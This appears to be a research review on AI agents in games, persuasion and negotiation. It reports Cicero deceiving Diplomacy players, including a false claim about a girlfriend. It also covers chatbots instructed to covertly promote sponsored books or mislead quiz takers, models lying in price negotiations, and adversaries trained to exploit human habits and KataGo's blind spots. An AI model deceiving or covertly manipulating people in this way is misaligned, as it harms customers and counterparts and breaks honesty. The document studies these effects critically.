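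Their own program, Ataraxos, surpassed them. In self-play, learners in such games tend to cycle through strategies that beat one another, as in rock-paper-scissors. The training reduces this cycling by first changing the strategy in large steps under a strong restraint, then in smaller steps under a weaker one. During a game, Ataraxos uses a second network to sample likely arrangements of the hidden pieces, tests candidate moves against each, and shifts its strategy towards the moves that did best, for the current move only.

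Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion. Niemeijer had three weeks, earned $100 for each win, and knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could probe for a weakness and then use it repeatedly, but he evidently did not find a dependable one. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees. Training it cost a few thousand dollars, while earlier industrial work on Stratego cost millions.

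### Language models at the poker table

An AI sales agent is more likely to run on a general language model than on a program like Libratus. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested more than a dozen such models over 5,000 hands each of two-player no-limit hold'em against a near-equilibrium program. All of them lost. The best, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4, released less than three years earlier, lost 136, about twice what a player loses by folding every hand.

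The four specialists lost nearly as much to Libratus, but that was a different opponent, so this does not show that GPT-5.3 plays as well as a specialist. The model also made mistakes that no specialist would make. In about 2% of hands it misread its own cards, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit, or the reverse. Before the flop (the first shared cards), it reraised only with its very best hands. An observant opponent could fold to these raises, but the benchmark's program does not adapt to its opponents, so the models could lose much more to someone who studied them. The company behind the benchmark sells the winning program and has an interest in showing a wide gap.

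Later results are less one-sided. *Poker Arena* (2026) ran 50 tournaments among seven models and found that four of them led on different skills. Keeping a memory between hands helped GPT, hurt Kimi and made no difference to Claude. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports expert-level play by language models without extra training or a poker solver, which suggests that much of the deficit comes from how people set the model up. These results come from the first half of 2026, and newer models may well do better. Provost and colleagues allowed no outside tools, and an agent that could consult a poker program would play about as well as that program.

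### Cicero and the question of deception

Diplomacy is much closer to bargaining. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, compete for territory. Every turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once, and their promises are not binding. Although all seven cannot gain together, any two can gain at the expense of the other five, so dealings between those two are general-sum. Because players negotiate by talking, a program has to persuade people who can refuse to cooperate with it.

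Self-play alone does not produce a good Diplomacy player. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, report that one algorithm was superhuman in a two-player version but did poorly among several people, because it had learned conventions that no human ally shared. Meta's program Cicero therefore started from records of human games, about 40,000 of them with the players' messages. To predict what each player will do, it assumes that player *i* chooses a strategy π to maximise

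*u*ᵢ(π) − λ *D*(π, τ),

where *u*ᵢ is the expected result, τ is what a person would typically do in that position after that conversation, and *D* measures how far the strategy departs from τ. A large λ predicts ordinary human play, and a small one predicts hard self-interest. Cicero recalculates after every message, so a promise changes what it expects, but it does not accept a proposal that would leave it badly exposed.

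A language model then turns the plan into messages. When Cicero suggests a move to another player, it considers only moves that the player is likely to make and picks the one that is best for itself, much as a seller might work out which prices a buyer would accept and ask for the highest. Filters discard messages that contradict the plan or would harm Cicero's prospects, for instance by revealing an attack to its victim.

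Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game. The league did not tell players that they faced an AI in these games, and no in-game message showed that anyone had realised.

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) went through the game records and called it "an expert liar" in *AI Deception*. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea to trick England. It then promised England that it would defend that sea, and reported back to Germany once England believed the promise. Another time, after a ten-minute outage, it told a player that it had been on the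 phone with its girlfriend.

Much of this conduct follows from Cicero's design. Cicero ties its messages to the moves it plans for the current turn at the time of writing, but it can change its plan after sending them. For later turns, it draws on a model that imitates people, so a promise about next year reflects what a person might say rather than what Cicero will do. Promises broken in these ways were not lies when Cicero made them. That defence does not fit the North Sea case, where Cicero had already made its agreement with Germany, or the claim about a girlfriend, which had nothing to do with moves. Diplomacy players accept lies about alliances as part of the game, but these players had not agreed to be misled about whether they were talking to a person.

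Park and colleagues' examples show that Cicero deceived people, but not how often. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured the frequency in 24 new games whose players knew that a bot was present. Cicero broke a commitment to a person in 0.76% of its messages, while people did so to each other in 1.5% of theirs. These rates are rough because only about half of the broken commitments that the detection software flagged were real, and the software looked for specific moves, so it could miss a false alliance like the one with England. The players suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected one another.

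Cicero was also less persuasive than people. Its suggestions changed a person's planned move 10.9% of the time, against 21.1% for suggestions from other people. Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games against people. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. In separate games among copies of Cicero, letting some of them talk barely affected their results, while the choice of country had a large effect. Cicero's advantage apparently came mostly from calculating moves well. Its language model was very small by current standards, so these results are poor evidence of how persuasive an AI negotiator would be today.

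### Champions with holes in their play

A program that beats experts can still be exploited. KataGo plays Go, where nothing is hidden, far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program purely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games. The second program is not good at Go in general. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late to save them. The same method also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to win with it without a computer's help.

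KataGo's developers and the researchers then tried to fix the weakness, but training KataGo on examples of the attack did not remove it. Some of the same researchers later tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

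Self-play leaves such holes because a program practises mainly in positions that its own style produces. The theoretical guarantee applies only when learning comes close to equilibrium, and a long run of victories does not show that it has. Libratus's developers could measure how exploitable a strategy was in simplified versions of poker. In one version, working out the end of a hand without the safety constraint raised exploitability from 41 to 397 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while the safe method cut it to 10. Yet poker programmers had long preferred the unsafe method because it won more in matches against other programs.

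A customer is unlikely to find a flaw like KataGo's, since the attack took a great deal of computing and repeated access to the target. But once one person finds a flaw, everyone who deals with the same software can use it, whereas the members of a human sales team rarely share a single weakness. If a phrase or a sequence of offers reliably gets concessions from a shop's agent, customers can share it within hours, and the shop has to fix the agent or withdraw it.

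### What a match leaves out

All the specialised programs relied on huge numbers of simulated games, with exact rules and a known score at the end. Sokota and colleagues therefore expect their methods to suit problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. A car sale has no such simulator, because neither side knows the other's limit and either can bring up something new, such as winter tyres, that changes what they are bargaining over.

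The four professionals who played Libratus had committed to 120,000 hands, with a $200,000 prize fund to keep them at it, so Libratus never had to persuade them to continue. In an ordinary card room, they would have left the table. A car buyer who feels outmatched can also leave at any point before she signs, so a seller's software has to keep her negotiating while it takes as much of the surplus as it can.

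## Experiments that target predictable human errors

Libratus beat four poker professionals while making almost no attempt to exploit their habits. Other programs need no special skill at a game, because they exploit the ways people learn, trust and respond to confident advice.

### An adversary trained on people's habits

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes a general method for building such a program. The researchers first record people doing a task in its ordinary form, and train a neural network to predict each person's next choice from her earlier choices and rewards. They then hold this network fixed and train a second program, the adversary, against it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The adversary scores points when the simulated person does what the researchers want. This training takes hundreds of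 thousands of steps, far too many to run with real people. The trained adversary then plays against new people. In two of the three tasks, the network is updated with each new player's choices as she makes them, and the adversary uses this record to pick its next move.

In the first task, players chose 100 times between two squares and earned one cent whenever a smiley face appeared. The adversary decided before each choice which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to put exactly 25 rewards on each square over the task. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on the choices of 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time.

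In simulations, the adversary began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once a player had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other square's rewards in rounds when she was unlikely to choose it. Some players occasionally tried the other square and returned to the target if they found nothing. Against these players, the adversary waited for a failed try and put a reward on the other square in the next round. These tactics were specific to people. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm steered that algorithm to the target 73% of the time, but steered the simulated people there only 58% of the time.

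The steering did not necessarily cost anyone money. A player who chose at random would earn 25 cents on average, and one who followed the adversary's lead might earn as much, since the adversary steered her by letting her find the target's rewards. The result shows that the adversary could control what people did, but not that it gained at their expense.

The second task tested attention. In each of 350 trials, players saw a shape and had to press a key if it was the common one, which appeared 90% of the time, or hold back if it was the rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it had no information about the individual player. After training on data from 770 people, it moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people make more mistakes. The 139 people who then faced it averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

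The third task, a trust game, most resembles a business deal. In each of ten rounds, the player receives 20 units, worth a cent each, and can invest any part of them with a trustee. The investment triples, and the trustee decides how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on data from 232 people whose trustee repaid at random, then trained one adversary to play the trustee and earn as much as possible.

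This adversary repaid generously at first and much less later. Suppose a cautious player invests 4 of her 20 units, and the investment triples to 12. If the trustee returns 9, she ends the round with 25 units, so investing looks worthwhile. If she invests 16 in a later round and gets nothing back, she has 4 units left and the trustee has 48. Against 209 people, the adversary earned significantly more than the random trustee had. A second adversary, trained with the same method to equalise earnings and tested on 155 people, produced a smaller gap between the two sides' earnings than either the random trustee or the first adversary.

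A random trustee is an easy standard to beat. The experiment did not include a human swindler, who would also repay early and cheat late, so it cannot show that the program is better at exploiting players than a person is. Players could protect themselves by investing nothing and keeping their 20 units a round. Dezfouli and colleagues do not report whether they told players that the trustee was a program. In the other two tasks, players saw only shapes on a screen, with no visible opponent.

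The method needs only small networks to simulate people. They had ten units in the task with the squares and three in the trust game, according to Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. Other researchers have since used the same approach on AI advice. They modelled how people respond to the explanations that come with an AI's recommendations, then altered the explanations to push people towards decisions the researchers had chosen, and people often noticed nothing odd.

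### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

A program can also exploit people without any data about them. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can fix the relation between the two players' average earnings, whatever the other player does. A player can use this in an extortion strategy to secure most of the gain from cooperation, and needs to remember only the previous round.

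Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski tested such strategies on people in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014). Each player earned 30 cents a round if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 cents and the other nothing. Their strongest extortioner always defected in the first round. After that, it cooperated with a probability of 69% if both players had cooperated in the previous round, and 54% if only the other player had. If the other player had defected, it always defected.

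Against a person who always cooperates, this program ends up cooperating in about 64% of rounds. Both players earn 30 cents in those rounds. In the rest, the program earns 50 cents and the person earns nothing, so the program averages about 37 cents a round and the person about 19. The same calculation gives the results for other strategies.

| How the person plays | Person earns | Program earns |
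|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Cooperates half the time, at random | 15.2 | 25.6 |
| Always cooperates | 19.1 | 37.3 |

*Average cents per round over a long game.*

In every row, the program earns three cents above 10 for each cent the person earns above 10. She can raise her own income only by raising the program's by three times as much. If she cares only about money, she should cooperate every time.

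Sixty first-year biology students at two German universities each played 60 rounds against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous. The instructions did not say whether the opponent was a person or a computer. The strong extortioner earned 19.2 cents a round, while the students it played earned about 12.8. It would have earned 37 cents a round if those students had always cooperated.

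The two generous programs opened by cooperating, always cooperated after the student had cooperated, and sometimes forgave a defection. The more generous one earned 23.7 cents a round, which was less than its opponents earned (about 28 cents) but more than either extortioner earned. Students cooperated in 68% of rounds with the generous programs and in 34% with the extortioners. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one student in thirty facing a generous program.

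Hilbe and colleagues estimate that when a student cooperated ten percentage points less often, the student lost 1.1 cents a round and the strong extortioner lost 2.9. They describe this refusal to cooperate as a form of punishment, and more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. Habit may also explain some of the refusals. Students cooperated 81% of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise. Since an extortioner opens by defecting and never cooperates after mutual defection, a student who copied its last move would have ended up in permanent mutual defection. Whether students refuse out of punishment or habit, the extortioner loses, because it earns well only if the other side keeps cooperating.

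Extortion pays better when the extortioner can replace their partner. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, people played each other and some could replace their partner. Those who used this power to extort averaged 27.1 cents, against 22.1 for those who did not. The extortioners' partners averaged 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. The extortioners chose their own behaviour, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, also found that people's attempts at extortion succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, and that cooperation collapsed in the other games.

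The students could hurt the extortioner because it had no other source of income. A retailer with a million customers loses very little when one refuses to buy, so refusing is a weak punishment unless many others do the same.

### Persuaders paid by results

Persuasion works by changing a person's beliefs, while extortion changes her payoff from cooperating. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who could earn a bonus. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and chatted about each one with a persuader trying to steer them to either the right or the wrong answer. The 50 most persuasive people and the most accurate quiz takers won £10 each, twice the basic fee.

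| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% |
| Human persuader, arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude, arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Human persuader, arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude, arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

*Results from 888 quiz takers, 180 of whom worked alone.*

Claude was therefore more helpful than the human persuaders when it told the truth and more harmful when it lied. Quiz takers gave the wrong answer that Claude argued for 46% of the time, but many would have got those questions wrong anyway, so the fall in accuracy from 70% to 55% is a better measure of the harm. The human persuaders were online volunteers, not salespeople, so the comparison is weak evidence of how Claude would compare with a professional.

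Claude wrote about five times as many words as the human persuaders and used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely". Those words were associated with greater success at persuading, which suggests that Claude benefited from people's tendency to trust a confident speaker. But the researchers did not vary the wording, so something else about its messages may explain its success. They had also told Claude that it was playing a consensual game in which it could lie. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 also misled people more often than the human persuaders had, but it had no clear advantage when arguing for true answers.

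Quiz takers knew their partner might be a person or an AI. Afterwards, 91% of those who had talked to Claude correctly guessed that it was an AI, but about half of those with a human partner also guessed AI. Recognising that their partner was an AI evidently did not stop people from believing it.

Catching Claude in a lie had a larger effect. Claude began about 13 percentage points ahead of human persuaders and lost about one point with each question, almost entirely because people stopped accepting its wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60% of the time instead of 73%, while human persuaders saw no such drop.

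### Steering shoppers and savers

Several experiments in 2026 tested persuasion when people had something to buy or money they could keep. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 regular readers of ebooks chose a book they expected to receive. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books first, 22% chose one, about the 20% expected by chance. Slightly more, 27%, chose one when a chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61% chose one. The five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had similar effects.

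The chatbots praised sponsored books, but the strongest predictors of their success were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. Shoppers are unlikely to notice this because they don't know what a fair description would have included. Only 22% reported any bias. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, only 15% did, and 41% still chose a sponsored book.

Only one group of the chatbot shoppers knew beforehand that the chatbot would promote certain products, and that group also saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book. In that group, 56% still chose a promoted book, compared with 61% of those who had no warning or labels. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about 400 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around ten percentage points, so labels may have a modest effect that it missed.

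It is unclear how much the shoppers lost. Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average than the rest, whereas a real shop would promote whatever earned it the most. Shoppers could also swap their book for $1. About a third kept the book, and the share was similar whether or not the chatbot had pushed it, which the researchers take as a sign of genuine conviction. The swaps also mean that most shoppers valued a book with an average price of $7.40 at less than $1, so they had little reason to choose carefully.

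In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked whether such influence extends to money. They tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance task, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one after either chatting with Gemini or reading cards that argued for one side. They could then keep a real bonus of about a dollar or invest it in their chosen mix, which they believed might double it, halve it or leave it unchanged. They thought they were testing an AI investment service and didn't know that Gemini had been instructed to favour one fund.

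People who had talked to Gemini were more likely to stake the bonus than people who had read the cards. In parallel tasks about health supplements and public policy, Gemini did not significantly change how many people gave up money. Manipulative tactics did not clearly help. In the policy task, Gemini used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30% of its messages when instructed to and in 9% otherwise, but it was about equally persuasive in both cases. In the finance task, too, the instructions made little difference to how many people staked the bonus. Staking it was not obviously a mistake, since a gamble with equal chances of doubling, halving and staying the same gains money on average.

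Comparisons with human writers show smaller differences. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, gave about 1,300 people a ten-cent bonus and showed them charity appeals written by people and by GPT-4.5, without saying which were which. The model's appeals raised slightly more. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found that results varied widely, largely with the context. A chatbot's success with ebooks therefore does not reliably predict how it would do with cars or mortgages.

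### Small stakes and the chance to learn

Most of these participants were playing for cents, and someone spending $10,000 would presumably check what a chatbot told her. Small stakes are a weaker objection for cheap, everyday purchases, which people make without much thought. A firm that gains a few cents on each can still make a lot of money. Higher stakes may also weaken a customer's resistance in some cases. The students who refused to cooperate with an extortioner gave up a few euros over an hour, and might have been less willing to give up a month's rent.

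Practice helps people in some settings. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis, reports that in most such experiments players adjust their investments to how trustworthy their partner has been. Claude's fading advantage fits that pattern. But quiz takers could sometimes recognise a wrong answer, while a shopper who hears a lukewarm description of a good book never finds out what she missed. She may also deal with a particular seller only once.

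If a customer learned, an adversary's model of her would become less accurate. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their networks on people who had never played against an adversary, and their program already steered real players to the target less often than simulated ones, 70% of the time instead of 76%. But a firm could retrain its model on the later behavior of all its customers at once.

Telling people that they face a machine could change the results in either direction. *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms* followed up earlier observations that players are less inclined to honour trust that an algorithm places in them. If so, an extortioner known to be a program might get even less cooperation than the one in Germany did. But people may also see little point in punishing software that cannot feel resentment or shame, and so might cooperate more. None of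 these experiments let people make a counter-offer, which is a customer's main defence when bargaining with a language model over a price.

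## Experiments in which people bargain against AI

Few experiments have let people bargain freely with a language model and recorded how much of the surplus each side won. The most detailed is PieArena, in which Zhu and colleagues had business students negotiate with GPT-5 over the price of a property and later over a job offer. GPT-5 won a clearly larger share of the surplus than the students in the property sale, but not in the job negotiation.

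### Selling a property to GPT-5

In the property sale, the student was the seller and GPT-5 the buyer, and they negotiated only the price. Neither knew the other's limit. The two limits were $200,000 apart, so each $2,000 change in the price shifted 1% of the surplus between them. Of 89 sessions, 82 ended in a deal. Zhu and colleagues randomly selected 68 of these to analyse, so that the student spoke first in half of them and GPT-5 had extra planning tools in half.

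GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average, or about $120,600, leaving the student about $79,400. The 95% confidence interval runs from 55.8% to 64.5%, so luck is unlikely to explain why GPT-5 took more than half.

The planning tools add two private steps before each message. In one, the model summarises the offers so far and infers what the other side wants and where its limits are. In the other, it sets a goal and chooses tactics for the next message, under instructions to open ambitiously and secure as much value as it can. Without the tools, and so without instructions on how to bargain, GPT-5 still took 58.1% of the surplus. With them it took 62.4%, but the difference could be due to chance.

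The students had some reason to settle for less, because the $200 lottery was a prize for completing a deal at any price, and students who held out too long risked getting no deal. But they were trained negotiators, so an ordinary seller might have done worse against GPT-5. Earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite found that such students negotiate better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than professionals.

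### Skill or the buyer's role?

Zhu and colleagues did not run a comparison in which students sold to other students. That comparison would have shown how much of GPT-5's advantage came from its role as the buyer. Students negotiated with each other only in a different exercise, about a job offer, for which the researchers measured the total surplus.

Their matches between models show how much a role can matter. In a similar price-only exercise, a homeowner and a contractor haggled over the cost of a job. To rank the models fairly, the researchers estimated the share that one side should expect as

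share = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>),

where *d* adds up that side's advantage in skill, the advantage of its role and the effect of speaking first. If *d* is zero, the side expects half. The role advantage alone came to 0.48 when the models had no planning tools, so a model in the favoured role would take 62% of the surplus from an equally skilled opponent. That is about as large as GPT-5's advantage over the students.

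The paper does not state whether the favoured role was the homeowner, who pays, or the contractor. If the property sale had a role advantage of the same size and it favoured buyers, GPT-5 and the students were about equally skilled, and they would have split the surplus evenly if neither role had an advantage. If it favoured sellers, GPT-5 overcame a disadvantage and would have taken about 70% in balanced roles. These figures are rough because they apply an estimate from matches between models to a different exercise with people, but they show that the experiment cannot separate the effect of role from that of skill.

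There is indirect evidence that skill played a part. In the contractor exercise, GPT-5 played each role equally often and averaged 63% of the surplus against twelve other models, clearly the best result of the thirteen. This does not prove that it bargains better than a trained student. Testing that would require a new experiment with students in both roles and pairs of students as a comparison. Judging by how widely the results of the property sale varied, it would take roughly 200 sessions with GPT-5 and 200 between students to detect a difference of five percentage points reliably.

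In the same matches from the contractor exercise, speaking first was a disadvantage. Between equally strong models in evenly matched roles, the one that spoke first could expect about 46%. This is probably because the limits were private, so the other side could learn something about them from an opening offer. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, by contrast, each side knows how much the other loses from delay, and making the first offer is an advantage.

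### A job offer with seven terms

In the job negotiation, a recruiter and a candidate had to agree on seven terms, including salary, bonus, start date, location and holiday. Both could gain by trading concessions. For example, the candidate could accept a lower bonus in return for their preferred city.

Students were randomly assigned to play the recruiter or the candidate, and GPT-5 always had its planning tools. In the 40 sessions that Zhu and colleagues analysed, again balanced by role and by who spoke first, students took 53.8% of the surplus. The confidence interval runs from 44.5% to 62.9%, so this share is not significantly different from an even split. The researchers conclude only that they found no sign of a medium or large difference. The data are compatible with a solid advantage for the students or a modest one for GPT-5.

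Having several terms to negotiate may not be why the students held their own in the job negotiation, because it differed from the property sale in other ways too. The students had a lesson on this kind of bargaining just before the job negotiation. They also did it as a take-home assignment, which makes outside help, such as a spreadsheet or another chatbot, harder to rule out. Roles were assigned at random, so a role advantage could not have skewed the average, as it may have done in the property sale.

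The researchers used another job exercise to measure how much value people and models create. Students negotiated with students, and each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The 23 pairs of students reached 87.4% of the largest possible surplus on average. Without planning tools, three models did significantly better than the students: GPT-5 (96.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (95.3%) and Grok 4 (94.3%). Six did significantly worse, including Claude Opus 4.5 (80.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (75.4%). With the tools, five models beat the students and none did significantly worse. The tools mostly helped weaker models and made no detectable difference to GPT-5.

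These averages count only valid deals, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached fewer of those with the tools (12 in 20 negotiations) than without them (20 in 20). If a failed negotiation counts as zero, the tools reduced its average from 75% of the possible surplus to 52%, even though the deals it completed with them were better.

Most language models at the time were not competent negotiators. The researchers ran this job exercise with 149 models that had shown they could walk away from an impossible deal. Only 20 produced a valid deal that left both sides better off in all six attempts. The thirteen models in the final comparison came from those 20 and from newer releases.

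The sessions between students and GPT-5 do not show whether these pairs create more value than two students would, because the paper gives no maximum for that exercise.

### Skill and lying in matches between models

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, but newer models do not always bargain harder. GPT-5.2, released four months after GPT-5, took only 51% of the surplus in the contractor exercise. A model's rank also depended heavily on the kind of deal. Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly when price was the only term but ranked first when there were several terms.

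| | Share, price only | Lies per 100 messages, price only | Share, several terms | Lies per 100 messages, several terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% | 29 | 56% | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 53% | 21 | 52% | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 38 | 46% | 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 35 | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 36 | 59% | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 50 | 54% | 23 |

*Average results against twelve other models, without planning tools, for six of the thirteen models.*

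To count lies, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 each transcript together with both sides' private instructions, and had it list every false claim of fact. Its counts matched those of two human readers fairly well on a sample of 96 transcripts. Lying was often more common when price was the only term. The researchers suggest this is because haggling over price alone relies on claims about costs, urgency or rival quotes that the other side cannot check. Gemini 3 Pro, however, lied half as often in the price-only exercise.

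In 3,270 deals with several terms, a side that told one more lie per message than its opponent took an average of 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. Gaps in lying that large were unusual, and a typical gap was associated with about 1.9 points. The calculation controls for which models were playing, so the result does not simply reflect stronger models lying more. The table shows no such pattern either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied the most in the price-only exercise and won the least. Planning tools cut GPT-5's lies in that exercise from 29 to 13 per 100 messages, while its share fell only from 63% to 60%.

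Even the small association may not be causal. For example, a model might lie more when it already has an advantage. The calculation also excludes failed negotiations, so it misses any deals lost because of a lie. It uses only matches between models, which cannot phone a rival contractor to check a quote. The paper gives no lie rates for the sessions with students, so it does not show whether GPT-5 lied to them or whether lying would have helped it.

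A second language model rated how suitable each side seemed for repeat business, based on qualities such as honesty, fairness and tone. Sides with better ratings took slightly less of the surplus, about 1.8 points less for a typical gap in ratings. If real customers judge the same way, a firm that haggles in the most profitable style could lose some repeat business.

### When both sides can see the split

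In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) studied a game in which both players always know how much of the surplus they have won, unlike the students in the property sale. Two players divide 100 points by taking turns to make offers, for at most three rounds, and get nothing if the last offer fails. The game is a short version of Rubinstein's in which each round of delay cuts the first player's points to 60% of their value and the second player's to 40%.

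If both players care only about money, the first player should offer the second 16 of the 100 points. In the last round, she could keep nearly all 100, which would be worth 36 to her after two delays. In the middle round, the second player would have to offer her 60, also worth 36 after one delay. He would keep 40, worth only 16 to him after that delay, so he should accept 16 at the start.

Seventy-eight people, mostly students, played ten rounds each at the University of Osaka in March 2026. A third of them played each other. The rest played GPT-5.4 and knew they were playing it. The model received only the rules of the game and no advice on how to bargain. For half of the people who played GPT-5.4, the points it won could become another participant's pay.

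| The person's opponent | Another person | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, earnings could go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Share of offers below 50 that the person accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Person's average points as first player | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Person's average points as second player | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

*Points are out of 100 and allow for the cost of delay. The acceptance rates are for opening offers.*

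People were a little less generous to GPT-5.4 than to each other. They proposed an even split in 27 of 130 opening offers to people, but in only 9 of 130 to GPT-5.4. Yet almost nobody offered as little as 16 points to either.

When GPT-5.4 had the advantage of moving first, it offered exactly 40 points in 128 of 130 games, and in 125 of 130 when its earnings could go to a person. This looks generous compared with the theoretical offer of 16, but it may also have been sensible, since people often reject low offers. Because GPT-5.4 hardly ever offered less, the experiment cannot show how much more it could have taken.

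People turned down some of these offers even though refusing could not earn them more. A player who refused 40 points could make the next proposal, but even all 100 points in the next round would have been worth only 40 to her. Similarly, in 40 of the 41 cases where GPT-5.4 refused a person's opening offer, it then proposed a split that was worth less to it than the offer. It typically proposed to give the person 58 points and keep 42, which would be worth about 17 after the delay. A program built only to maximise its earnings would have accepted the original offer.

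In this game, people earned slightly more against an unprompted GPT-5.4 than against each other (46.5 points versus 44.7, averaged over the two roles). They kept more when they moved first, and 2% of their games against the model ended with nothing, compared with 8% of games between people.

The experiment also offers evidence on whether people punish software that treats them unfairly. Overall, they refused unequal offers from GPT-5.4 about as often as those from people, but in the last five rounds they were more willing to accept them from GPT-5.4. Those who played against GPT-5.4 also reported less anger and disappointment. Evidence from other studies is mixed. According to Fu and colleagues, a 2025 experiment by Borthakur, Diep and Plaks found that people rejected unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person, and Erlei and colleagues found in 2022 that many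 people would give up money to avoid bargaining with an AI at all.

The clearest change came when GPT-5.4's earnings could go to somebody else. People accepted nearly every unequal offer, although they did not make more generous offers themselves. Their acceptance rose even though the instructions only hinted that another person might receive the AI's earnings. Participants learned that their own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings, and most worked out that the same was true of others. They also refused less often even though refusing cost them less in this condition, since their own points counted towards their pay only half the time.

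This condition is closer to real commerce, where a firm or a person always receives what the agent wins. A seller might get better terms by having its agent mention the family that owns the shop. But in Osaka the person who stood to gain was another student, and customers may feel less sympathy for a large company. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because there were only 26 people in each group and 21 refusals of unequal offers by those who faced the program.

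### A trading game in which people and models never met

In another experiment, language models gave away far more, but to each other. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people played a trading game in groups of three. The researchers then gave groups of identical AI agents the same starting positions. People played only people, and each kind of agent played only its own kind, so the results cannot show who would exploit whom.

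Each player began with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value for each other colour, from 10 cents to $1. If one player valued blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, they could both gain by trading blue for green. Each player proposed three trades, the other two accepted or refused, and people received their gains in cash.

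Some of the AI agents were language models from May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The others were "Bayesian" agents, programs the researchers wrote for this game alone. A Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values the other players might place on the chips, with a probability for each, and rules out those that don't fit the players' choices. For example, if a player accepts two green chips in return for three blue ones, that player must value blue chips at less than 33 cents. The agent then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

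In the version with three colours, groups of people captured 59% of the largest possible gain and groups of GPT-4o agents captured 62%. Across all versions, Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42% to 45% and the Bayesian agents captured 74% to 80%.

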